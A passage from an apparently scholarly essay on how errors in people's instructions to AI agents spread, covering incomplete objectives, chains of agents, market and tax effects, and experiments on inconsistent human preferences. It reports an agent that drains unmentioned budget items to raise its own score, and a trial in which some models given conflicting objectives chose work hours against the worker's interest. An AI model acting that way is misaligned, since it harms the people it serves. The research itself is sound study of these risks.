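With weighted scores, errors favoured the options the agent knew least about, because a large error can push a score far above the rest. Here, errors work against those options, because the distance from an ideal match can't be less than zero and, with many attributes, extra noise nearly always moves a clone further away. The searcher benefits, since matches with accurate clones really are closer on average, but people who posted less about themselves online lose out.

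### Attributes missing from the report

Leaving an attribute out of a report amounts to giving it a weight of zero. If twenty independent attributes of a house matter equally and the report includes only ten, the agent still gets about 71 per cent of the attainable gain. The agent ignores the other ten, so on average they are neither good nor bad.

An agent does more harm when the missing attributes compete with the reported ones for money, time or space, because it can then improve its score by cutting the missing ones. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses this case with a model in which the principal values L attributes of the world but the agent's objective covers only J < L of them. Limited resources make it impossible to have more of everything. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which pursuing any such incomplete objective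 indefinitely makes the principal's utility arbitrarily low.

For example, an owner might have $100,000 to spend on a kitchen, a bathroom, insulation and wiring, and value each at the natural logarithm of the thousands of dollars spent on it. Each time spending on an item is halved, its value falls by the same amount, with no lower limit. The owner tells the agent about the kitchen and the bathroom. The agent starts from a builder's plan that spends too little on them and moves money to them step by step.

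| Kitchen and bathroom, each | Insulation and wiring, each | Agent's score | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $40,000 | 4.6 | 12.0 |
| $25,000 | $25,000 | 6.4 | 12.9 |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | 7.4 | 12.0 |
| $49,000 | $1,000 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| $49,900 | $100 | 7.8 | 3.2 |

The agent's score rises at every step, but the owner gains only at first and then loses more and more. The early gains might persuade the owner that the instructions were good. Taking the last $900 from each unmentioned item adds almost nothing to the agent's score but removes more than half of the owner's remaining value.

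The result depends on the harm having no limit. If the owner valued each item at the square root of the spending, the agent would still spend nothing on insulation and wiring, but the owner would keep about 71 per cent of the best possible value. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the attribute, since a house without decorative tiles is only a bit worse but one without safe wiring may burn down.

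The set of available options also limits the harm. The traveller's agent could choose only among flights that airlines sell, and no airline sells a 300-hour layover. An agent that designs the option itself, such as a budget, a schedule or a contract, can make a neglected attribute much worse.

One of the two changes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to let the objective refer to the whole state of the world, including attributes the principal has not described. The agent can then, for instance, leave those attributes as it found them. In the renovation, this would protect the wiring, but it would also prevent the first, useful transfer, because the builder's initial plan allocated too much to wiring.

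The other remedy is to let the principal update the objective as the agent works. An owner who checked the budget when it reached $25,000 for each item could add insulation and wiring to the instructions before any harm was done. This works only if the agent takes steps small enough to interrupt and the owner notices what is missing. Neither remedy helps with a nonrefundable ticket, which the agent buys in a single step.

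### Deliberate exaggeration

A principal may also misreport on purpose because they expect the agent to avoid certain results. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) model a user who knows what they want but not which options exist. The AI agent knows the options and relies on the user's report to value them. It searches for the option with the highest reported value minus a penalty, which its designer sets to steer it away from certain results.

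In the paper's example, a user wants help writing an email. Each email has a score for humour and a score for professionalism, and the user declares how much weight to put on each. The two weights are scaled so that their squares sum to one, so a humour weight of about 0.71 treats the two qualities equally. The user knows that the agent can write a purely funny email or a purely professional one, and that it applies a penalty of 0.2 to the funny one. If those were the only options, the agent would write the funny email only for users who declared a humour weight above 0.8. Users who preferred the funny email less strongly would have to exaggerate their humour weight to get it.

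The agent can also write a professional yet funny email, which gets half marks for humour and full marks for professionalism, or a mediocre one, which scores two-thirds on both. Their penalties are 0.35 and 0.25 respectively. The table shows which email the agent returns for each declared weight, and what that email is worth to a user whose true humour weight is 0.79.

| Declared weight on humour | Email the agent returns | Value to the user |
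|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | Professional | 0.61 |
| 0.70 to 0.74 | Professional yet funny | 1.01 |
| 0.74 to 0.86 | Mediocre | 0.94 |
| Above 0.86 | Funny | 0.79 |

Immorlica and colleagues point out that a user who doesn't know about the professional yet funny email would rationally declare a weight above 0.8, and so miss the email they would like best. The user gets the mediocre email whether they report honestly or exaggerate a little, and exaggeration does worse than honesty only when the declared weight is above about 0.86. To get the best email, a user who cares a lot about humour has to understate how much they care.

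A user who knew the penalties and the options exactly, and could report any preferences, could cancel each penalty by adding it back into their report. Most people know neither the penalties nor the options exactly, so they adjust by trial and error. An adjustment that worked on one request may fail on the next because the available options have changed.

The example also shows how a hidden penalty removes the limit on losses described at the start. An agent that follows only the report switches between two options when they score equally under the report. If the report is nearly right, the principal also values them almost equally and loses little from the wrong choice. The email agent switches at 0.70 because its penalty makes two emails score equally there, but the user values one at 0.61 and the other at 1.01. By declaring 0.69 instead of 0.71, this user loses 0.40, about two-fifths of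 the value of the best email.

### When a small error stays small

When an agent ranks options only by the report, a small error does little harm if the report covers every attribute on which the options differ substantially and the errors in the weights are small compared with the weights themselves. Many errors in the same direction can still add up, but independent errors partly cancel. The harm is smaller still if the options that are better on one attribute aren't much worse on another. This all applies to a single decision, because errors can behave differently when one agent's output becomes another agent's instructions.

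An agent can partly check whether a reporting error would change its choice by varying each reported weight before it buys anything. Flight B is the best of the three for the traveller if they value avoiding an hour of layover at between $9.26 and $200. The true figure was $30, so reporting a third of that or six times that would have led to the same ticket. If the range had been $28 to $33, the agent would have had a reason to ask the traveller about the figure, provided the flights it would choose inside and outside that range differed enough in value to make the question worthwhile.

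An agent cannot discover an attribute the report omits by changing the weights on those it includes. The traveller asked only for the cheapest flight, so every positive weight on the fare led to Flight A. To catch the mistake, the agent would have had to compare the flights on attributes the traveller had not mentioned and notice that Flight A's 31-hour layover was very long.

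## How errors pass along chains of agents and into prices

The Melbourne traveller gave one instruction to one agent, which bought one ticket. In a large company, an instruction may pass through several managers before anyone acts on it, and an AI agent may split a task among other agents. Each works from what the one before passed on, so an early error becomes part of the instructions of everyone after.

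### Control loss in a hierarchy

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used this problem to explain why firms do not grow without limit. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Bartlett, who had people pass a text or a drawing along a chain. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's sketch, and an owl became a recognisable cat.

Williamson's model uses one number, a, for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If a is the same at every level, workers n levels below the top carry out aⁿ of what the top manager intends. If a is 0.95, workers five levels down carry out 77 per cent of those intentions. Even with a at 0.99, 37 per cent remains after 100 handovers. Williamson noted that this loss of control occurs even when subordinates share their superiors' goals, and that conflicts of interest make it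 worse.

One assumption behind multiplying the fractions is independence, meaning that each level loses the same fraction of whatever has survived so far. If all five levels misunderstood the same 5 per cent of the top manager's intentions, the other 95 per cent would get through however long the chain was. Only tests on long tasks can show whether AI agents' errors build up at a steady rate.

The other assumption is that nobody further down the chain corrects the error. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) defend it by arguing that a garbled instruction is unlikely to reach the worker correctly. But a foreman who receives an order for 500 left-hand gloves and no right-hand ones can probably guess what went wrong.

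Even occasional repairs greatly improve accuracy. Suppose a correct instruction passes through a chain of 100 agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of making it wrong. Without repairs, it is still correct at the end 37 per cent of the time. If each agent also has a 10 per cent chance of fixing a wrong instruction, that figure rises to 91 per cent, and a longer chain would hardly lower it.

Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Zhong in which agents in a chain can both fix and introduce errors. For decisions with two options, the best order depends on each agent's chance of fixing an error divided by its chance of introducing one. Agents with a higher ratio should act later. For example, suppose one agent fixes half of wrong decisions but spoils 10 per cent of right ones, while another fixes 30 per cent and spoils 2 per cent. If 20 per cent of decisions start out wrong, 14 per cent end up wrong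 when the agent that spoils fewer decisions goes last, and 16 per cent when it goes first. Hadfield and Koh think the final decision-maker is likely to be human at present, but that better AI agents could reverse the order.

### When an early mistake changes later decisions

In a sequence of decisions, a loss at one level often makes a loss at the next more likely. Williamson's formula does not include this effect. For example, a flight that leaves Melbourne on Tuesday afternoon can land in Washington late on Tuesday night, because it crosses the date line. An agent that overlooks this might assume the flight lands on Wednesday and book both the hotel and the airport transfer for that day. The traveller then arrives with nowhere to sleep, and the agent has to decide whether to pay $400 for the last room at the airport, which the traveller's instructions did not cover.

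*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studies this problem in programs that learn by copying an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and that in the situations the expert gets into, the program chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε. The paper proves that the program's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can happen at any step, and it can increase the loss at every later step by taking the program into situations the expert never demonstrated.

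The table gives the extra cost when ε is 0.001. The third column assumes that the program gets every step wrong after its first mistake, at a cost of 1 each time.

| Steps | Upper bound, T²ε | Program never recovers | Each mistake costs at most three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 40 | 18.8 | 0.6 |

Going from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the number of steps lost to mistakes for a program that never recovers from one, but only doubles it for a program that loses at most three steps per mistake.

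Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, developed DAgger, a training method that can bring a program closer to the last column. DAgger first trains the program on the expert's runs. The program then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation it got into with the action they would have taken. DAgger adds these labeled situations to the training data, retrains the program and repeats the process. In tests on a kart racing game and Super Mario Bros., it did better than earlier methods.

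The extra cost under DAgger is at most about uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Here ε is the error rate in situations the program itself gets into. It may be higher than the ε in the first bound, because the program also has to learn how to recover from its own mistakes.

If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that in the worst case no method can avoid this, even if it can question the expert throughout. The traveller's agent would need to ask about ordinary trips and also about what the traveller would do at midnight without a room, but no answer would help much if every hotel were full.

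### What stops an error from spreading

A check stops an error only if someone compares the work with what the principal originally wanted. A manager who compares it with the instruction they received will approve work that perfectly follows a garbled instruction. Williamson pointed out that information also degrades on its way up a hierarchy. If instructions going down and reports coming back up each passed through five levels, with 95 per cent accuracy at each level, only 60 per cent of what the top manager intended would be both carried out and accurately reported back.

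Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue from a simulation that the leaders of every organisation eventually lack the information to work out what has gone wrong. A leader can partly avoid this by visiting the shop floor instead of waiting for reports. Similarly, the principal of an AI agent can check the booking itself rather than the agent's summary of it.

How often a principal should check depends partly on how hard the work is to undo. Suppose each of 100 steps has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake that spoils everything from that step on. A principal who checks only at the end discards an average of 37 steps. Checking every ten steps cuts this to about five on the first pass, provided each check catches every mistake. If one of the steps is buying a nonrefundable ticket, the principal has to check before the purchase.

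Checks also work better when the checker makes different mistakes from the agent. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) recorded who introduced and who caught errors when a person and several AI agents ran X-ray experiments together. The lead agent introduced 45 to 61 per cent of all errors and caught 41 to 48 per cent. The person once noticed that the measurements had shifted towards one of the structures under study, which led the agents to find a bias in how they were collecting data. In another case, the person wrongly told the team that no data had been collected, and the lead agent corrected this using files on disk. The agents often found problems through code and logs, while the person could tell when results made little physical sense.

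Random errors partly cancel even if nobody checks for them. If 100 agents each add a cost estimate that is about $10 too high or too low at random, the total will typically be off by about $100. But if every agent forgets the same $10 fee, the total will be $1,000 too low.

### From purchases to prices

Whether agents' errors cancel out also determines whether they affect people who never use an agent. Hadfield and Koh identify two distortions when AI agents buy things for people. Even if prices stay the same, an agent may buy a worse bundle than its principal would have chosen. If many agents make mistakes, their purchases can also change prices, which no longer reflect how much people want one thing relative to another. Airlines might see strong demand for cheap flights with terrible layovers and schedule more of them, leaving fewer good flights for travellers who book their own.

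Hadfield and Koh give two conditions that together rule out the second distortion. The market must be large enough that each buyer has little effect on prices, and agents' mistakes must be independent and average to zero. Under these conditions, excess purchases by some agents offset missing purchases by others. The first distortion remains, because a traveller stuck in an airport for 31 hours gains nothing from another agent's opposite mistake.

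Suppose a million travellers use agents, and each agent misjudges what a refundable ticket is worth to its traveller by a typical $40, in a random direction. If the errors are independent, the average error across all the travellers is typically $40 divided by the square root of a million, or 4 cents. Now suppose all the agents are copies of one model, and a quarter of the variance in their errors comes from a misjudgement they share. The errors specific to each agent still average out, but the shared error typically leaves the average off by about $20, and would do so even with a hundred million travellers. If equal numbers of travellers used each of four models whose shared errors were independent, the average would typically be off by about $10.

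The mistakes also have to average zero in what agents buy, and they may not do so even if they average zero in what agents believe. Suppose the value of a luxury item to buyers follows a normal distribution, and its price is two standard deviations above the mean. About 2.3 per cent of people value it enough to buy it. If agents misjudge each person's value by an independent random error that averages zero and has half that standard deviation, 3.7 per cent of people end up with one, which raises demand by about 60 per cent. Demand rises because many more people value the item below its price than above it, so more of them get one by mistake than miss out by mistake.

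Hadfield and Koh expect copies of the same agent, within and between firms, to make correlated mistakes that do not cancel out. Their example is the 2010 Flash Crash, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and was probably made worse by automated trading. The study they cite found that automated market makers could not bear enough risk to absorb heavy selling. That is a different problem from many copies misjudging the same thing, so the example is weak evidence for correlated mistakes.

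### Distortions that lower prices

Distorted purchases can sometimes help buyers. In *Flexible Demand Manipulation*, Dai and Koh (2024) study a monopolist that charges everyone the same price. Before the price is set, someone else can raise the amount that particular buyers are willing to pay. Dai and Koh mainly have persuasive advertising in mind, but Hadfield and Koh apply the result to AI agents whose choices differ from their principals' preferences.

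In the paper's main example, scaled up here to dollars, a monopolist sells a product that costs nothing to make, and people's values for it are spread evenly from $0 to $100. The monopolist charges $50 and half of them buy, so it earns $25 per person in the market. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get minus what they pay, averages $12.50 per person.

Now suppose that everyone who values the product at between about $7 and $27 becomes willing to pay $27. At that price 93 per cent of people buy, and the monopolist again earns $25 per person. Dai and Koh assume that it picks the lower of two equally profitable prices, so it charges $27 rather than $50. Measured by what the product was originally worth to people, average consumer surplus roughly doubles to $25. But about a fifth of people now pay more than the product is worth to them, in some cases nearly $20 more.

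This requires someone to pick the right buyers and raise their willingness to pay by the right amounts. If agents misjudged each person's value by a random amount of up to $20 either way, the monopolist would still charge $50. Average surplus would fall slightly, to about $11.80, because some people would buy by mistake and others would mistakenly not buy. If the distortions served the monopolist, the price would rise to about $82. By the paper's formulas, buyers would then lose an average of about $19 per person in the market, so they would be better off as a group without the product.

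*Nonlinear Pricing with Misspecified and Arbitrary Perception of the Marginal Price* (2021) finds a similar trade-off when customers misjudge the price of one more unit. A larger misjudgement can raise average consumer surplus while making some customers worse off. A company could in principle design its agents to lower prices in this way, but the agents would then buy some users things they would be better off without.

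### Taxes when an agent chooses the work

Governments may also find it harder to tell whether a policy helps or harms people when agents choose for them. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) examine this problem for income tax, using a model where an AI agent decides how much a person works. The agent might do this by recommending hours or ranking shifts on a gig platform.

The standard theory of income tax assumes that people choose their own hours. Someone who takes home $30 for an extra hour keeps working until an hour of free time is also worth $30 to them. Working slightly less then barely changes their welfare, because the free time they gain is worth about as much as the pay they lose. An economist can therefore ignore changes in hours when working out how a small tax change affects people's welfare.

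Suppose instead that agents have put two workers on 40 hours a week. Both earn $40 an hour and take home $30 after 25 per cent tax. The first worker values an extra hour of free time at $38 and is working too much, while the second values it at $22 and would like more work. After a small tax rise, both agents cut two hours. Leaving aside the extra tax, the first worker is about $16 better off and the second about $16 worse off. The government sees two equal incomes each fall by $80 a week.

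The execution wedge, as Zhang and colleagues call it, is the value to a worker of a little more take-home pay minus the burden of the extra work. It is zero for people who choose their own hours freely. In the example, it is minus $8 per hour for the first worker and plus $8 for the second. A higher tax rate does some good if agents tend to make people work too much, because it reduces their hours, but it does additional harm if agents tend to make them work too little. Income data alone cannot show which is happening. A government that could work out a range for the average wedge, weighted by how strongly each person's income responds to tax, could also work out a range for how much a small tax change would help or harm people.

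Zhang and colleagues ran 4,500 trials with five AI models to see how different models might create such wedges. Each option listed weekly hours, after-tax income, unmet need, fatigue and a score. Models told to serve the worker faithfully chose the highest-scoring option in essentially every run. When the instructions included a conflicting objective, Claude still mostly chose the highest-scoring option, GLM mostly chose options with lower incomes, GPT-mini mostly chose options with higher incomes, and Qwen sometimes chose lower incomes and sometimes higher ones. People who all used GLM, or all used GPT-mini, would therefore tend to have errors in the same direction.

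The faithful runs are less reassuring than they look, because the models could read the score. When they had only a formula for the score, their rankings matched it much less closely. When they had only the hours, income and other facts, their rankings hardly matched it. An agent choosing shifts for a real worker would usually have no score or formula.

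## Laboratory experiments on the consistency of people's choices

Without a score or a formula, an agent has to learn what a worker wants from the worker's answers and choices, and it learns less if these keep changing. For *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of invented life stories that differed in income, length of life, work and family, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Four weeks later, 2,051 of them saw one of the pairs again. They picked the same life 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

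At least four things could explain the other 26 per cent:

- **Random noise.** The person skimmed a story or clicked the wrong button.
- **Context-dependent preference.** Something relevant had changed, as when someone just back from a funeral cares more about a long life.
- **No settled preference.** The person had never ranked such lives and made up an answer each time.
- **Deliberate randomization.** The person could not decide and chose to give each life a turn.

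Abdel Haq and colleagues treat all of this inconsistency as noise. They assume that people sometimes answer from a stable preference and otherwise answer at random. On that assumption, a 74 per cent match means that about 30 per cent of answers are random. But the same figure could come from people who answered carefully both times and changed their minds in between. An agent should average out noise, but if it averages answers that differ because the context changed, it will serve the person badly on both occasions.

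### Choices that go round in circles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce choices that no ranking could explain. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. From each gamble to the next, the prize fell by 25 cents and the probability of winning rose by 1/24, which was shown only as a slightly larger slice of a disc. He expected some people to ignore such a small difference in probability and take the bigger prize, but to notice the difference between the first and last gambles.

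Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who seemed prone to intransitive choices, and had them choose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One student picked the larger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but in only 15 per cent of choices between the two extremes. Six of the eight showed a cycle of this kind, and Tversky judged five of these cases statistically significant. The students were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

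He also proved a theorem about people who compare two options one attribute at a time, weight each difference according to its size, and add up the results. Their choices are always transitive when there is one attribute, but with three or more, transitivity is guaranteed only if the weight is strictly proportional to the difference. For example, suppose three houses score (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 1) for garden, light and quiet, and a buyer counts a difference of two points as four times as important as a difference of one. The buyer prefers the second house to the first, the first to the third, and the third to the second. These preferences form a cycle even though the buyer uses all the information about every house.

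Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, doubt that Tversky found intransitive preferences. In their example, a student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places. Two-thirds of the time she prefers the alumni centre to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni centre. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, though the overall pattern makes her look irrational. Tversky's test would count her as intransitive because it is based on what a person chooses most often.

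Regenwetter and colleagues' own test allows a person's ranking to change from one choice to the next, provided that the person always has a ranking. If someone prefers x to y 90 per cent of the time and y to z 90 per cent of the time, both preferences must hold together at least 80 per cent of the time, so the person must choose x over z at least that often. Under this test, only one of Tversky's eight students departed significantly from transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, using updated prizes and adding two new sets of gambles. One student failed the test, on two of the three sets.

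This removes most of the evidence for intransitive preferences but doesn't show that preferences are transitive. Someone whose preferences really were circular, and who made a mistake one time in three, would produce exactly the adviser's record. Tversky's explanation has not done well in other tests either. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices between gambles fitted any rule of the kind he proposed. The adviser is the more useful case for an agent. If it averaged her choices, it would find three places tied for first, but if it knew her timetable, it could predict every choice.

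### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked about the same bets in two different ways instead of repeating one question. They first asked people which bet in each pair they would rather play, then asked them to price each bet separately. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the second gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average.

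| Participants | Stakes and type of price | Priced the long shot higher after choosing the likely bet | Priced the likely bet higher after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Imaginary, selling price | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Imaginary, buying price | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Real, selling price | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness should produce both kinds of reversal, choosing the likely bet but pricing the long shot higher and the opposite, at more similar rates than the experiments found. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of an interview, one student had chosen the likely bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but had priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. He said, when asked, that he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

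The second experiment used 49 pairs of bets, enough to show how each attribute affected people's answers. Of the two payoffs, only the size of the possible loss affected their choices, and only the size of the possible win affected their prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that someone naming a price starts from the amount to be won and adjusts downwards, while someone choosing has no such starting point. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) similarly concludes that payoffs count for more in pricing because payoffs and prices are both in dollars. An agent that asks a person "what is this worth to you?" may therefore learn different weights than it would by asking them to choose between pairs of options.

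The economists Grether and Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible explanations for the reversals, including that the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals still occurred. Among people who chose the bet with the higher chance of winning, 56 per cent of prices contradicted the choice when pay was fixed, and 70 per cent did when pay depended on the decisions.

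These results are also a problem for software that learns preferences from behaviour. Such software often assumes that the probability of someone choosing an option rises exponentially with its value, so people make mistakes but usually pick the better option. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people depart from the best choice in systematic ways that this model leaves out. Preference reversals are a clear example, because the model cannot give the likely bet a higher value when people choose than when they set prices, however much noise it allows.

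### Prices from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students at MIT to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, and to say whether they would buy each of six products for that many dollars. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that they might have to buy something. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the 20% with the lowest offered $16.

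Almost all of the same students valued the keyboard more than a trackball, and a highly rated wine more than an ordinary one. One student's prices, and the differences between them, would therefore have looked sensible, with no sign that the general level was arbitrary. An agent could learn one student's prices perfectly and still not know whether to spend $40 on a keyboard.

Anchors moved prices a long way in the original experiment, but it is unclear whether they usually do. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) repeated the manipulation with ordinary market goods and found only very weak anchoring, and none when people valued lotteries.

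### The Allais pattern

The economist Maurice Allais described a kind of inconsistency that involves neither prices nor anchors. In a version from Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979), 95 people made two hypothetical choices involving amounts in Israeli pounds.

| | Safer option | Riskier option | Chose the safer option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% |
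| Choice 2 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 35% |

According to expected utility theory, a person gives each outcome a value, multiplies it by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total. If winning nothing is worth zero, anyone who takes the certain 3,000 must value 3,000 at more than 0.8 times the value of 4,000. The second choice divides both probabilities by four, so the same person should again prefer the safer option. At least 45 per cent of the participants took the certain 3,000 but then chose the riskier option. No values for 0, 3,000 and 4,000 can explain both of their choices, however they feel about risk.

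Most people seem to give extra weight to certainty, so a drop in probability from 100 to 80 per cent feels larger to them than the proportionally equal drop from 25 to 20. Researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake or a reasonable preference. Either way, an agent that stores one value per outcome will get either the choice between 100 and 80 per cent or the choice between 25 and 20 per cent wrong, and AI agents have been less accurate at predicting people who choose this way.

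### The same question three times in a row

If people answer the same question differently because their mood has changed or they have misread something, their answers should stop varying when the repetitions come one after another. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) tested this with 80 students in Los Angeles in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*. In one part of the experiment, the repetitions were far apart and unannounced, while in another, the students knew they would see each question three times in a row.

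Agranov and Ortoleva found that 90 per cent of students changed their answer to at least one repeated question when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 per cent did when they were consecutive. Nearly all the changes came on questions where neither lottery was clearly better, such as equal chances of 38, 38, 38 and 77 tokens against equal chances of 16, 16, 94 and 94. At least once, 29 per cent of students gave up a token, worth five cents, to have a computer toss a coin for them. Most of those who had varied their consecutive answers later said they had done so on purpose, typically to hedge. Only one decision counted for payment, so students could not spread risk across decisions. Under expected utility theory, a mixture of two lotteries is never better than the better of the two.

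The students who varied their answers were also more likely to show the Allais pattern, which fits theories in which people like to mix options. But the experiment can rule out changing preferences only if we assume that preferences stay fixed for the few seconds between consecutive questions.

*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes a later experiment in which people could set the probability of getting each of two options. When the options were a sure amount and an even chance of $20 or nothing, people on average wanted to mix the two whenever the sure amount was between $5.30 and $12. An agent that asked them for a single price would get one number from that range and would not know how wide the range was.

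People may mix options because they like mixing or because they cannot compare the options, and Agranov and Ortoleva accept that the evidence fits both explanations. Adeney designed an experiment to separate the two and, in *Motivating Mixtures*, attributes most mixing to ordinary variability in choice and small shares to a taste for mixtures and to incomplete preferences. People certainly do randomize deliberately, but it is still unclear how much of everyday inconsistency this explains.

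### Scoring a person's consistency

The experiments described so far test for particular inconsistencies. To score a person's choices as a whole, economists ask them to spend a series of budgets at different prices and check their choices for the cycles that GARP rules out. Almost everyone violates GARP at least once, so a pass-or-fail result is not very informative. The Afriat index measures how severe the violations are. It is the largest fraction to which one could shrink every budget in the comparisons and eliminate the violations.

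The shopper who contradicted themselves over tea and biscuits spent $12 on one basket when the other cost $9, and then did the reverse. If each $12 budget counts as only $9, neither purchase shows a strict preference any more. The index is therefore 9/12, or 0.75, and one can say that the shopper wasted up to a quarter of their money. If the rejected basket had cost $11.40 in one of the weeks, the index would have been 0.95, because removing either preference breaks the cycle and the index uses the smaller budget reduction.

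Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, asked 1,182 Dutch adults to divide each of 25 budgets between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, with each equally likely to be chosen. The average index was about 0.88. Richer, better educated and younger people scored higher, and men scored higher than women. An index one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes, education and families. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that the index measures the quality of people's decisions outside the laboratory, although the correlation cannot show that inconsistency made anyone poorer.

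A consistency score doesn't measure how good someone's choices are. Someone who always put everything in the first account would get a perfect score, even if the second paid twice as much, and the adviser with three classrooms could get a low score without choosing badly. But an agent that learns from past choices will have more trouble with people whose choices are inconsistent. In this sample, those were more often older people and people with less money and education, who may also have the most to gain from help.

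### Which experiment can tell what

| Explanation | Design that can detect it | What the design leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Show people their contradictory answers and let them revise | Whether they revise to please the experimenter |
| Context-dependent preference | Change one feature of the question at random, such as pricing instead of choosing | Which version, if either, reflects what they want |
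| No settled preference | Change a feature that should not matter, such as an arbitrary number | Whether a preference would form with more experience |
| Deliberate randomization | Announce that the question will repeat, or sell a coin toss | Whether people mix because they cannot compare the options |

Researchers can detect inconsistent choices by repeating a question weeks later, counting cycles or computing an Afriat index, but none of these methods identifies the cause. Unfortunately, an agent usually has only records of this kind.

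Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used the design in the first row. They asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, such as transitivity or the rule that the Allais pattern breaks, and the answers could affect their payment. Participants then chose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule they had picked, they could change the choice, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone. Most people wanted the rules, and many changed their choices to fit them. For those who did, the first choice was a mistake by their own standards, and an agent that copied it would repeat a choice they would have corrected. However, people may endorse a rule such as transitivity because it sounds sensible in the abstract, without having thought about cases where they would want to break it.

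Charles Plott, who had set out to discredit preference reversals, later proposed that people discover their preferences. They respond impulsively to an unfamiliar problem, he argued, but with practice, feedback and real incentives they come to act on consistent preferences they already had. Research on reversals gives this account some support. As Collins and James (2015) recount, reversals persisted despite the changes that Grether and Plott made, but Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, made them less common in experiments that included markets. In Los Angeles, most students who were asked consecutive questions were still varying their answers late in the session. This is only weak evidence against Plott's account, because they had received no feedback.

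Even if Plott is right, his account gives little reason to expect consistent choices from house buyers, who get almost no practice. People do get practice with routine purchases, unless they delegate them to an agent from the start.

### What an error is without a stable preference

If a person would pay $20 for a keyboard after seeing one number and $50 after seeing another, they may have no settled preference against which to measure a reporting error.

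*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes a criterion for judging outcomes when people choose inconsistently. One option is unambiguously better for a person than another if they never choose the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. If they sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, the criterion does not rank the two options. The analyst may exclude a choice only with independent evidence that something went wrong, such as the person misunderstanding what was on offer.

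For the keyboard, this gives a range instead of a single figure. An agent that pays $60 has made an error, because the buyer is $10 to $40 worse off than if it had bought nothing. An agent that pays $15 has done well. If it pays $35, the buyer is somewhere between $15 worse off and $15 better off, and measuring the same preferences further would not narrow that range. The Melbourne traveller's case is easier. If they would never take the 31-hour layover once they had noticed it, buying that ticket was an error, even if their choice between the other two flights depends on which they see first.

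The criterion is cautious, so a single slip can prevent it from ranking two options. If the traveller once clicks on Flight A by accident, A no longer counts as unambiguously worse than B until someone shows that the click was a mistake. If a quarter of answers changed over four weeks, as in the life-story experiment, the criterion would often produce no ranking unless the analyst could first separate noise from everything else.

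When people's choices depend on the prices they have just seen, an agent can also prove less by asking for their consent. Suppose the agent shows a buyer a $90 keyboard, then offers one at $45, and the buyer agrees. The buyer might have refused the same $45 keyboard after seeing one for $15, so their consent does not show that the purchase made them better off.

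## Field evidence from course allocation and from school and job matching

Universities and hospitals already use computers to make choices for people based on their reports. A student or junior doctor submits a ranking or a set of scores, a computer assigns places using everyone's submissions, and each person keeps that place for a term or for years. The computer follows each report exactly, so these systems are a good place to study how much people lose through mistakes in their reports.

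### Choosing courses at Wharton

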